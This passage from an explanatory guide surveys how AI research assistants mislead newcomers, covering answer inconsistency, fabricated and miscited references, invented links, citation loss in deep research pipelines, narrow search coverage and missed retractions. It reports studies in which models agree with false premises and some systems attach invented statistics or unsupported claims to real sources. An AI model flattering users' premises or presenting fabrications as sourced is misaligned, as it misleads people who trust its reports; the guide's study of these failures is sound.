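If the assistant gives no useful sign of doubt, the user can ask again in a new session and compare the answers. A model picks its words partly at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. It gives the same answer each time for a fact it has learned well. If it hasn't learned a person's birthday, many dates are about equally likely, so the answer changes, as happened with Kalai's.

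Kalai and colleagues tested an automatic version of this check. The model answered each question twice, and the system replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two disagreed. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent of all questions, while its right answers fell from 49 to 42 percent. A newcomer is better off with this result, but a developer competing on accuracy has a reason not to use the method.

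The check misses errors that a model repeats. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals was true or false. They gave the same prompt ten times, to GPT-3.5 in 2024 and to GPT-5 mini in 2025, and compared the answers with the articles' findings. Accuracy rose from 76.5 to 80 percent.

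GPT-5 mini gave the right answer all ten times for 72.9 percent of the hypotheses and the wrong answer all ten times for 13.9 percent. Consistency was therefore a weak guarantee of accuracy, since about one in six of its consistent answers was wrong. When its answers varied, it was right only about half the time, so inconsistency was a good warning sign.

Some press coverage got these figures wrong. NEIGRIHMS Library's *Study finds ChatGPT gets science wrong more often than you think* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was consistent about 73 percent of the time, but that figure is the share of hypotheses ChatGPT got right every time. The article also quotes Cicek as saying that in several cases "there were five true, five false."

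Both models in that study are now old, and GPT-5 mini was a small model even then. *Humanity's First Exam* has results for current ones. It contains 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. A variant might rename the people in a puzzle or change the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times. The main score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right, four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row.

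| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Kelly and colleagues emphasise the last column, but the middle two matter more to someone who repeats a question. The difference between them is the share of questions that would get both right and wrong answers in four tries. For GPT-6 Luna, a small model, this is about 24 percent, so repetition would expose many of its errors. For GPT-6.2 Astra it is only 0.4 percent. Astra rarely fails, but when it does, it usually fails every time, and asking again would almost never reveal the error.

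Rewording the question may work better. In most of the question families where a leading model failed at all, it failed on only one of the four variants and got the other three right every time, so a user who asked two versions would often have seen a conflict. This evidence is indirect, since the authors chose questions that some models had already failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Trying a different model may not reveal the error, since in one family 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

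A model may give the same answer every time because many sources confirm it or because many sources repeat the same mistake. If a model has a 90 percent chance of giving a popular wrong answer on each try, a majority vote over ten tries will almost certainly be wrong. Repeating a question therefore works best for catching invented details, such as dates, and worst for catching common misconceptions.

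### Leading questions

The user's wording can also introduce a misconception. Skycak's blog post *An Interview Question for LLM Research Assistants* proposes testing any assistant that claims to do research by asking it for a research summary on how students' working memory capacity and learning styles affect their success at school, especially in mathematics. The question mentions the two together as if both were established. Working memory capacity, roughly how much a person can keep in mind at once, does affect learning. But Skycak points out that research does not support tailoring lessons to a student's supposed learning style, for example by giving "visual learners" more pictures.

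A search can make the problem worse. If someone asks, "How does matching lessons to learning styles improve maths results?", an assistant may search for "learning styles", "matching" and "improve". Many websites promote the idea, as do articles in predatory journals, which charge authors a fee and do little reviewing. These pages match the query well, and the assistant summarises them. The references may all exist and match the assistant's summary, so a user who checks them would find nothing wrong.

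Ben Stolovitz, whom Willison (2025) quotes, uses assistants as "secondary librarians" because they reliably find articles that his own first searches miss. But he distrusts them for the same reason, writing that ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it — and brings citations."

In the study of business hypotheses, when the original research had not supported a hypothesis, GPT-5 mini correctly called it false only 16.4 percent of the time. This may partly reflect what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Cicek and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT has a strong tendency to confirm the statements it is given.

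This also makes the overall accuracy of 80 percent less impressive. The model identified so few of the unsupported hypotheses that it could have reached 80 percent only if at least 76 percent of all the hypotheses were supported. Someone who answered "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76 percent. Cicek and colleagues adjusted for chance by assuming that a guesser would get half the answers right, which is too easy a standard here.

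Sycophancy may not fully explain the 16.4 percent, however. A model might say "true" because it defers to the user, or because it has learned that published hypotheses are usually supported. Asking about each hypothesis and its opposite would help separate these explanations, because a model that simply agrees would accept both statements.

*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that current models still have the problem, at least on simple questions. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. People do this too. When asked about a treaty for an event that had never happened, three of the four human testers named a real treaty.

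A newcomer can ask the assistant in one session for evidence that teaching to learning styles improves results, and in another for evidence that it makes no difference. If the assistant supports both claims with equal confidence, its agreement with either is weak evidence that the claim is true. The newcomer can then ask what controlled experiments have compared, without suggesting which answer they expect.

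## References that do not exist or do not support the claim

A newcomer who wants to check an assistant's answer usually starts with its references. That works only if they lead to real works that say what the answer claims. A reference can fail in four ways:

- The work does not exist, which makes it a fabricated reference.
- The work exists, but the reference gets its details wrong, such as the authors, year or page numbers.
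- The link is dead because the page has gone, or invented because no page was ever there.
- The work exists but does not say what the answer cites it for, which makes it an unsupported citation.

A title search usually shows whether a work exists, and clicking a link shows whether it opens, but someone has to read the source to find out whether it supports the claim.

One reference can have several faults. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe one that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found under his name in a dental journal. Its title resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that the team had checked all of its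 suggestions. Some studies would count this reference as fabricated and others as real with wrong details, which is one reason their error rates differ so much.

### How a model composes a reference

A model answering from memory writes a reference as it writes everything else, by adding one likely piece after another. Naddaf and Quill take apart an AI-generated reference to a 2022 article called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions". No such article exists, but each part is plausible:

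1. The first author, J. L. Schleider, has published on single-session interventions for teenagers.
2. The two co-authors have published with Schleider.
3. The title shares words with papers that these authors really wrote.
4. The journal is the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The volume number, 18, fits the year, and the page numbers fit the volume.
5. The DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs but leads nowhere.

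The model generates each piece of a reference to fit the pieces before it, and never checks whether the whole reference exists. The same process gives a correct reference for a famous paper because the training text repeats that reference many times. A model can also get some details right without having seen the article, because they follow a pattern. For example, if a journal publishes one volume a year, the year determines the volume number. Page numbers and the last digits of a DOI usually follow no such pattern, so the model must either have memorised them or look them up.

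Early chat models often fabricated references. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, cite a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder that found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated. They also cite a 2024 study by Chelli and others, in which real references had the right title more than 96 percent of the time but the right DOI only 16 to 20 percent.

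Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for influential articles on 25 topics in psychology. Of the references presented as real, 36 percent of GPT-3.5's and 5.4 percent of GPT-4's were fictional. GPT-4 gave many other fictional references with a warning that they might not be real. With those included, about 23 percent of its references were fictional, so much of its advantage over GPT-3.5 came from these warnings.

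Naddaf and Quill report a later test in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews containing 176 references. Nearly 20 percent of the references were fabricated and 45 percent of the real ones contained errors, so only about 44 percent were both real and free of errors.

### Real papers, wrong details

Many assistants now search before they answer, and Rao and Callison-Burch tested how accurate the resulting references are. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search switched on, the title and first author or authors of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. For each paper, the models had to return a BibTeX entry, a structured record that reference software can read. The researchers then compared up to nine fields in each entry, including the year, journal, page numbers and DOI, with bibliographic databases. Because the models were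 given the titles, the test doesn't measure how well they choose papers to cite.

The models got 83.6 percent of the fields right, but only 50.9 percent of the entries were right in every field. Most of the faults were omissions. The models left out 10.1 percent of the fields, got 3.5 percent partly right, and filled 2.8 percent with details that were invented or came from another work or version. A missing issue number doesn't stop a reader from finding a paper, so entries with such omissions are still useful for a first pass. The test was lenient on authors, however, because it compared only the first author's surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname, accuracy on the author field fell from 91 to 80 percent.

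How well known a paper was made more difference than its subject or the choice of model:

| Papers | Fields right | Entries wholly right (worst and best model) |
|---|---|---|
| Popular: the most cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

The share of correct fields was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, although the models ran a search for more than 97 percent of the recent papers. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still rely heavily on memory. They think a model often finds the right paper and then reconstructs its details from memory instead of copying them. They concede that no provider's interface shows which details a model copied.

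Part of the fall may also have come from search indexes that had not yet caught up with new papers. The researchers gave this explanation for why GPT-5 got 60 percent of the fields right for AI papers from 2025 but only 35 percent for those from 2026. Its training data ended before either year, so memory can't explain that difference. The overall fall was also much smaller for Gemini, at less than 10 points, than for Claude, at nearly 39.

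Half the entries were completely right only because the errors clustered. Clustered errors affect fewer entries than independent errors would, and the same is true of long answers. The 2,793 entries had 23,103 fields that the researchers could score, or about 8.3 each, and 83.6 percent of those fields were right. If the errors had been independent, about 23 percent of the entries would have been completely right (0.836<sup>8.3</sup>), less than half the actual share.

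When the year was wrong, the DOI was also wrong in 91 percent of cases. Rao and Callison-Burch take such clusters of errors as a sign that the model retrieved the wrong paper, and suggest that checking the author, year and journal is enough to catch this. But they counted only 14 entries with three or more fields that clearly came from another source, and 463 others with three or more errors of various kinds. Missing fields count as errors, so many clusters may be entries that a model left incomplete.

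### Links that lead nowhere

Assistants often give a link instead of a full reference. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. When a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as dead if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as invented if it had none.

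Between 5 and 18 percent of each system's links failed, and 3 to 13 percent were probably invented. These are four of the ten systems:

| System | Links per question | Failed | Dead | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
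| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |

Dead links are a mildly good sign, since they suggest that the system retrieved its links from an outdated search index. GPT-4o had no dead links, so every link that failed was probably made up. However, the archive is incomplete, and a real page missing from it would count as invented. The figures in the last column could therefore be too high, even though Rao and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative.

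The study concludes that deep research systems invent links more often than models with ordinary search (10.7 percent compared with 4.8 percent). But it tested only two such systems, and nearly three-quarters of their links came from Gemini. The other system, OpenAI's, invented a smaller share of its links than the average model with ordinary search, so the evidence for a higher rate comes only from Gemini.

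On a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields, three newer models produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2 percent failed. The rate ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in healthcare, so the overall average can mislead a newcomer about their own field.

Software can largely fix this fault. When the three models could test their links before answering, fewer than 1 percent of the links in their final answers were confirmed as broken, although the tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent. Even when a link opens, the page may not support the claim.

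### How a deep research report loses its support

A deep research system retrieves plenty of real pages, but it may cite one for something the page does not say. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe how open-source systems of this kind divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. The details vary, but a report typically goes through five steps:

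1. Plan: a lead agent, called the orchestrator, or a separate planner breaks the question into parts.
2. Search: a search engine returns pages for each part.
3. Read: searcher agents condense the pages into summaries or short extracts.
4. Write: researcher agents combine the summaries into notes, and the orchestrator turns the notes into a report.
5. Cite: the orchestrator attaches sources to its sentences, using the citations that came with the notes.

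Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on. Suppose a system investigates whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's disease. One extract, from a trial of 32 patients, says that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold. Another, from an article on heart disease, says that it makes blood less viscous. A researcher agent merges them into "Fish oil thins the blood and helps patients tolerate cold" and cites both. The orchestrator shortens this to "Fish oil is an effective treatment" and keeps only the second citation. The cited article is real and sounds relevant, but it does not mention Raynaud's disease, and the final claim omits the trial's "may".

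Researchers measure citation errors in two ways. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing support that get it from a cited source. If ten sentences need support, five cite one source each, and four of those sources support their sentences, accuracy is 80 percent and recall is 40 percent.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured citation accuracy by giving early commercial systems 100 PhD-level tasks from 22 fields and having a language model compare each cited statement with the linked page. The last column of this table is a rough estimate from the other two columns.

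| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90% | 31 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 84% | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81% | 111 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78% | 41 | 12 |

Gemini's reports contained the most supported citations and also the most unsupported ones. A reader who checked five random citations from a Gemini report would have had about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one unsupported citation.

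These judgments were either "support" or "not support". *CompareDR* (2026) uses a finer scale of full support, partial support, contradiction, too little source material to judge, and no citation. Under its instructions, the AI judge must not treat a page it could not fetch as contradicting the claim, or accept a bad citation because other sources support the claim. A claim can be true even if its cited source does not support it.

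Accuracy also excludes uncited sentences, which some systems produce in large numbers. *DREAM* (2026) tested an open-source system that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The system scored only 4.78 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely tied claims to particular sources. Its factuality score, however, was 58.15, the best of the three systems compared. A newcomer might find its reports informative but would have no practical way to check them.

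*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark by Perplexity, grades reports on 100 tasks against checklists that experts helped to write. Perplexity's own system, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored highest at 70.5 percent, ahead of Gemini Deep Research at 59.0 and OpenAI's o3 system at 52.1. Perplexity had an interest in the result, but it drew the tasks from requests where its users had been dissatisfied, and experts revised any checklist on which its system scored above 90 percent. Only about 12 percent of the checklist items concern citations, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a report's citations are accurate.

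Hirsch and colleagues tested the three open-source systems that ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026, using 20 of its tasks. They measured recall, the share of sentences needing a source that had one supporting them. Recall was 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

They then compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. Agents that handled one page at a time made few errors. AI-Q's extracts were faulty in 3.8 percent of cases and MS-Agent's summaries in 0.9 percent. The rate was 62 percent when an AI-Q agent summarised all the pages from a search together, and 71 percent for researcher agents, which combine those summaries. The agents also ran on different models, so merging sources may not account for all of the difference.

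Hirsch and colleagues traced each error in the final reports back through the agents to its origin. In AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors began with the orchestrator. About 30 percent of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support, and the rest were citation faults, such as dropping a source or using a note that had no source. In MS-Agent, 52.6 percent began with the orchestrator, and some citations pointed to the system's own notes instead of a source. In TrajectoryKit, all of the errors began with the orchestrator, which often attached an invented statistic to a real page.

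The method probably attributes too many errors to the orchestrator. It starts from the finished report, works backwards and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If a researcher agent wrote an unsupported note and the orchestrator then dropped the note's citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. This may partly explain why AI-Q's researcher agents, which make mistakes in 71 percent of their sentences, account for only 14.8 percent of the errors in its reports. Another reason is that many of their notes never reach the report.

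A change to AI-Q somewhat supports the idea that merging lowers citation quality. When the orchestrator received the extracts instead of the researchers' notes, citation accuracy rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent and recall from 64.5 to 69.7 percent. The margins of error are wide because there were only 50 tasks.

A system can also make unsupported claims because it never found the evidence it needed. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, examined 100 reports from each of two systems. Step Deep Research made statements that its sources did not support in 80 reports, apparently to fill sections that the task required. In 23 reports, it ignored conflicting sources or relied too much on one source. Open Deep Research, which ran on GPT-5, had the first problem in 25 reports and the second in 10, but 51 of its reports drifted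 away from the question. GPT-5 also judged the reports, so it may have undercounted errors in those it had written.

### What reaches publication

Some of these references end up in published papers. The largest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

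Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in two large databases, set aside references to non-academic material, and looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some real references still failed to match because of a garbled title or an obscure journal. The share of failures was fairly steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they used that share as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. As a hypothetical example, if 15 in 1,000 references failed to match in 2022 and 19 in 1,000 did in 2025, the estimate would be 4 in 1,000. The method doesn't show which of the 19 are fabricated.

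By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. That came to about 12,700 hallucinated references in one month. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. Almost two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, for which they had checked a 10 percent sample.

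The estimate assumes that without AI the share of failures would have stayed at the baseline, which may not be quite true. Databases have had years to add the works cited in 2020 but only months to add the newest works cited in 2025, so the estimate could be too high. The Google Scholar search should limit this problem. The method probably also misses some fabrications, because it accepts a title as real if several papers cite it, even if they all copied the same fabrication. The link with AI is well supported, since papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more hallucinated references.

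Researchers who cited made-up works tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last-named author had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than authors on comparable papers, and in PubMed Central the difference was 27 percent. Papers by one author or a small team had higher rates of made-up references. Most affected papers contained only a few among many real ones, so a reader can't spot them by looking for an obviously fake list. The made-up references also tended to carry well-known names. When the listed authors were real people, they had 69 percent more publications than those listed on comparable genuine references.

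Screening removed only some of the hallucinated references. Moderators at arXiv don't systematically check reference lists. The papers they rejected had a much higher rate of hallucinated references than those they accepted, but 78.8 percent of the hallucinated references still got through. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, where editors and reviewers left in 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references. That figure excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it doesn't measure how many papers with false references they turned away.

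An audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, published as a letter to *The Lancet*, counted papers with fabricated references rather than the references themselves. It covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. One in 2,828 papers had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

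In the audits, the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, but the estimated share of papers affected varies. Topaz's figure for 2025 is about 0.2 percent. In Zhao's data, the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by at least 2 percentage points in every collection. Naddaf and Quill, working with the company Grounded AI, sampled about 4,000 publications from 2025 and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 of these, about 1.6 percent of the full sample, cited at least one work that did not seem to exist.

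The gap between the estimates is probably due in part to their methods. Topaz's team used AI to separate fabricated references from real ones with informal or shortened titles, while Zhao's method counts every unmatched title above the baseline. The estimates also cover different publications. The evidence that fabricated references are increasing is therefore stronger than the evidence for how common they are.

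False references can also make later checks harder. Google Scholar can list a work solely because another paper cites it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries with no real publication behind them. A newcomer who searches for a fabricated title may therefore find an entry for it, which shows only that somebody cited the work. Confirming that the work exists requires finding the work itself or the publisher's record of it.

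### Why published rates are lower than test rates

In some laboratory tests, half or more of a model's references were fabricated, but in most published collections, fewer than one reference in 200 is fabricated. These rates don't conflict, because they measure different things.

A laboratory test counts only references that a model produced, while a published paper also includes references its authors already knew or found themselves. If a fifth of a model's references were fabricated and nobody checked them, only about one reference in 50 would have to come from the model to produce arXiv's rate of 0.39 percent. Many high laboratory rates also come from models working from memory, while by 2025 many authors were using tools that search. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2024 study in which models without search got the worst possible hallucination score and tools with search scored close to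 zero.

Authors and editors remove some of the false references before publication. Zhao and colleagues regard the rates found in laboratory tests as an upper bound because those tests leave out human checking. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. In January 2026, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because they contained fake references.

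The published rates also cover only one of the four faults. Zhao and colleagues counted works whose titles don't exist, so their rates leave out real papers cited with the wrong authors or for claims they don't support. They think citations that don't support the claim are the more common fault, but reliable ways to detect them across a whole literature are still being developed.

Authors and editors remove some bad references before a paper is published, but someone on a first pass sees all the references the assistant gives. To estimate how many of those will be bad, tests of similar tools are therefore a better guide than the rates found in published papers.

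## What the assistant's search leaves out

A newcomer who checks every reference in an assistant's answer can still get a distorted picture of the field, because the answer may leave out most of the literature. Readers can look up a false statement, but they would notice a missing paper only if they already knew about it.

### Precision without coverage

A search can return almost only relevant papers (high precision) and still miss most of the relevant ones (low coverage, or recall).

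Suppose that 40 trials have tested a treatment, and 28 found a benefit while 12 did not. An assistant lists ten real papers. Nine are trials of the treatment, and eight of those found a benefit. Precision is 9/10, or 90 percent, but coverage is 9/40, or about 23 percent. The list also makes the treatment look better than the full set of trials does, because trials that found no benefit make up 30 percent of the full set but only 11 percent of those listed.

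The user can work out the precision by reading the ten papers the assistant returned. Working out the coverage requires knowing the total number of relevant papers, 40 in this case, which a newcomer doesn't know. Researchers who test assistants estimate coverage by comparing the results with a list that an expert or a librarian has compiled, so their findings depend on how good that list is.

### Eight projects in physics and cosmology

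*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for eight new research projects, on topics from gravitational waves to the laser machining of ceramics. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic searched the literature in the usual way and chose up to 50 of the most important papers. Other students, who did not know the projects, gave three assistants from mid-2025 a short description of each project and asked for up to 50 papers. The researcher who had done the original search then marked the irrelevant suggestions.

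The percentages in this table are worked out from the published counts.

| Assistant | References returned | Relevant | Also chosen by the expert | Share of the experts' 194 papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 62% | 17 | 9% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 87% | 18 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 325 | 52% | 11 | 6% |

Deep Research had high precision but missed nine in ten of the experts' papers. Hell and colleagues counted a match only when the expert and the assistant listed a paper in the same category, such as "recent" or "highly cited". This rule hardly affected the result. Judging from their other counts, ignoring the categories would have added at most 14 matches across all three assistants.

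The team also checked the 641 references that the experts had not chosen. They classed 22 (3 percent) as fabrications and 408 (64 percent) as "metadata mismatches", meaning real papers with at least one wrong detail, most often the first author. The other 211 were fully correct. Gemini produced 21 of the 22 fabrications. Deep Research produced none, and 78 percent of its references were fully correct.

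The true fabrication rate may be higher than 3 percent. If a reference's DOI worked, the team compared the reference with the paper it led to. An invented reference with another paper's DOI would therefore have counted as a real paper with wrong details. In 54 cases the title, first author, year and journal all differed from those of the paper the team found. If all 54 were invented, the rate would be about 12 percent.

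In July 2026 the team used ChatGPT Pro 5.5 to repeat one project, on whether certain massive fields could have driven inflation, the very rapid expansion of the early universe. The assistant returned 44 papers with no faulty references, but only four were among the 14 on the expert's list for this project. ChatGPT-4o had also found four of the 14, in a list of 37 different papers.

After a year of progress, the faulty references on this project were gone, but the overlap was unchanged. This is only one project, so the result may not hold in general. But as references become more accurate, checking them reveals less about how good the search was.

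### Poor coverage or a different judgement?

An overlap of four papers suggests a failure only if the expert's list is the right one. The experts accepted as relevant 119 of Deep Research's suggestions that they had not chosen themselves. Their own lists contained only 18 of the 137 relevant references that Deep Research returned, or 13 percent, so the experts do almost as badly when the comparison is reversed.

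Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If the experts' 194 papers are the marked fish and Deep Research's 137 are the second catch, the 18 papers found by both are the marked fish caught again. The eight projects would then have 194 × 137 / 18 ≈ 1,480 relevant papers between them, or about 185 each. Two people who each picked 20 papers at random from 185 would share about two. The estimate assumes that the two searches were independent, and the true total is smaller if people and assistants look for different kinds of paper. Even so, a low overlap is normal when two searches each find a small part of a large literature. The two versions of ChatGPT shared only seven papers.

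However, some of the gap does seem to come from a weakness of the assistants. Hell and colleagues noticed that the assistants stayed close to the keywords in the project description, while the experts also chose foundational papers and work from neighbouring fields. For the inflation project, the expert included basic papers on the theory of the fields themselves, while neither version of ChatGPT went far beyond cosmology. A newcomer can't easily make up for this, because seeing that the neighbouring work matters takes knowledge of the field.

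The prompt may be partly at fault, because it did not mention the recent result about massive fields that had motivated the project. Explaining where a question came from gives the assistant more to search with.

To tell poor coverage from a difference in judgement, a study would need a second expert's list of papers for each project. The assistants' 9 percent would be a clear failure if two experts shared half their papers, but unremarkable if they shared a tenth.

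A quick background search needs less coverage than a thesis or a systematic review, as Polk Research Intelligence's *AI Found the Sources. Did It Find the Literature?*, a guide from a university library in Wisconsin, points out. For a first pass, missing 150 of 185 papers may do no harm if the other 35 include the central works and both sides of the main dispute. The physics study is only partly reassuring here. Deep Research found 12 of the 51 papers that the experts classed as highly cited, 6 of the 102 recent ones and none of the 12 reviews, though it suggested 30 other reviews that the experts accepted as relevant.

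### How the wording and the run change the results

A librarian can usually produce a more thorough list than one researcher. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) compared results from four widely available AI tools with a list that librarians had built from Scopus (a large database of journal articles), Web of Science and Google Scholar. The audit used up to 20 results from each of 16 runs. The tools answered a plain-language request in some runs, and in others they turned it into a Boolean query, which joins search terms with AND, OR and NOT, that was then run in Scopus.

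When given plain-language requests, the tools often returned fewer papers than requested, gave references that failed the checks, and produced results that overlapped little with the librarians' list. Boolean queries produced a full set of results in more runs, and more of the references were traceable. These gains are in the quality of the records and do not show that Boolean queries found more of the literature. The results still varied from run to run.

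Tay explains that the same Boolean query usually returns the same results as long as the database has not changed, and that a user can see exactly why the search included or excluded a paper. The variation in the assistant's results probably comes from the model, which may write a different query each time. A user who saves the query can run it again, show it to a librarian and add missing terms, which isn't possible with a plain-language search that hides its steps.

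In *Literature discovery with natural language queries*, Kiepura, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested nine discovery platforms and found that those based on language models often returned many false positives when the query was precise.

Deep research systems vary even more. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) asked Google's system the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times. They compared every pair of reports by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two reports share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The median similarity was 0.12 for names of organisations, products, techniques and so on, and just over 0.01 for cited links.

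A typical report cited 79 links and contained 162 different names. Two typical reports would share about 35 names but only one or two links. The reports agreed most on governments and known groups of attackers, which are few and famous, and hardly at all on security products and techniques. For most kinds of name, the tenth report added about as many new ones as earlier reports had.

Pykälä and Kaski tested one system on one question and counted two links as the same only if the addresses matched exactly, so two reports could cite different pages that support the same fact. But a user who runs such a system once gets a small sample of what it could have found, in a report that looks complete. Running it again is an easy way to find more sources, although even ten runs did not produce a stable list in this test.

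### What assistants favour

Repeating a search may not fill every gap, because assistants tend to cite papers that are already heavily cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that, among references researchers had confirmed were real, the median number of citations ranged from 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 had the highest rates of invented references and showed the weakest bias toward famous papers. Other models may invent fewer references partly because they cite mostly famous papers, which leaves out more of the literature.

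Open-access papers, which anyone can read for free, were also overrepresented. They made up at least 90 percent of the confirmed references from GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, but typically make up only 50 to 55 percent of the literature. This matters in fields such as superconductivity, where fewer than half the experimental papers in the 2024 test were open access.

*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' citations with those human authors had made at the same point in the same paper. This is a fairer standard than the median paper in a field, because a reading list should include well-known work. The researchers removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to write replacements that cited real papers. The papers appeared after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised the original citations.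 When citing work to support a claim, some models chose papers with about four times as many citations as those the human authors chose.

The models were also less critical. About 19 percent of human authors' citations disputed the cited work or contrasted it with their own, compared with 11 to 17 percent of the models' citations. The papers the models cited for contrast were also 1.6 to 3.3 years older on average than those human authors cited for contrast. Letting GPT-5.1 search the web hardly changed the tone of its citations. Missing recent criticism is a particular problem in a first pass, because a newcomer will have more trouble finding it than finding a famous paper. However, the task was to complete someone else's sentence, and a user who asks directly for criticism may get more of it.

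The evidence on a paper's age is less consistent than the evidence on its fame. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models favoured recent papers, highly cited papers and papers in prestigious journals.

*'GenAI' Literature Search Tools and Scholarly Diversity* (Chandler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 20 articles from five AI tools and five conventional databases on four topics in higher education. Both the tools and the databases favoured highly cited articles and high-impact journals, but the AI tools' results came from a much wider range of countries. The study's listed measures do not include language, so the results do not show whether AI tools neglect work that is not in English.

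### Retracted papers

A search can also find a paper but miss its retraction notice. Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and his team chose 217 articles that journals had retracted or that contained disputed claims. For each one, they gave ChatGPT the title and abstract and asked it 30 times to judge the article's quality. Khedkar reports in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that none of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a serious concern about the article's reliability, and most articles got high scores. When the team asked whether claims from retracted articles were true, ChatGPT gave a broadly positive answer almost two-thirds of the time and called a claim false only 1 percent of the time.

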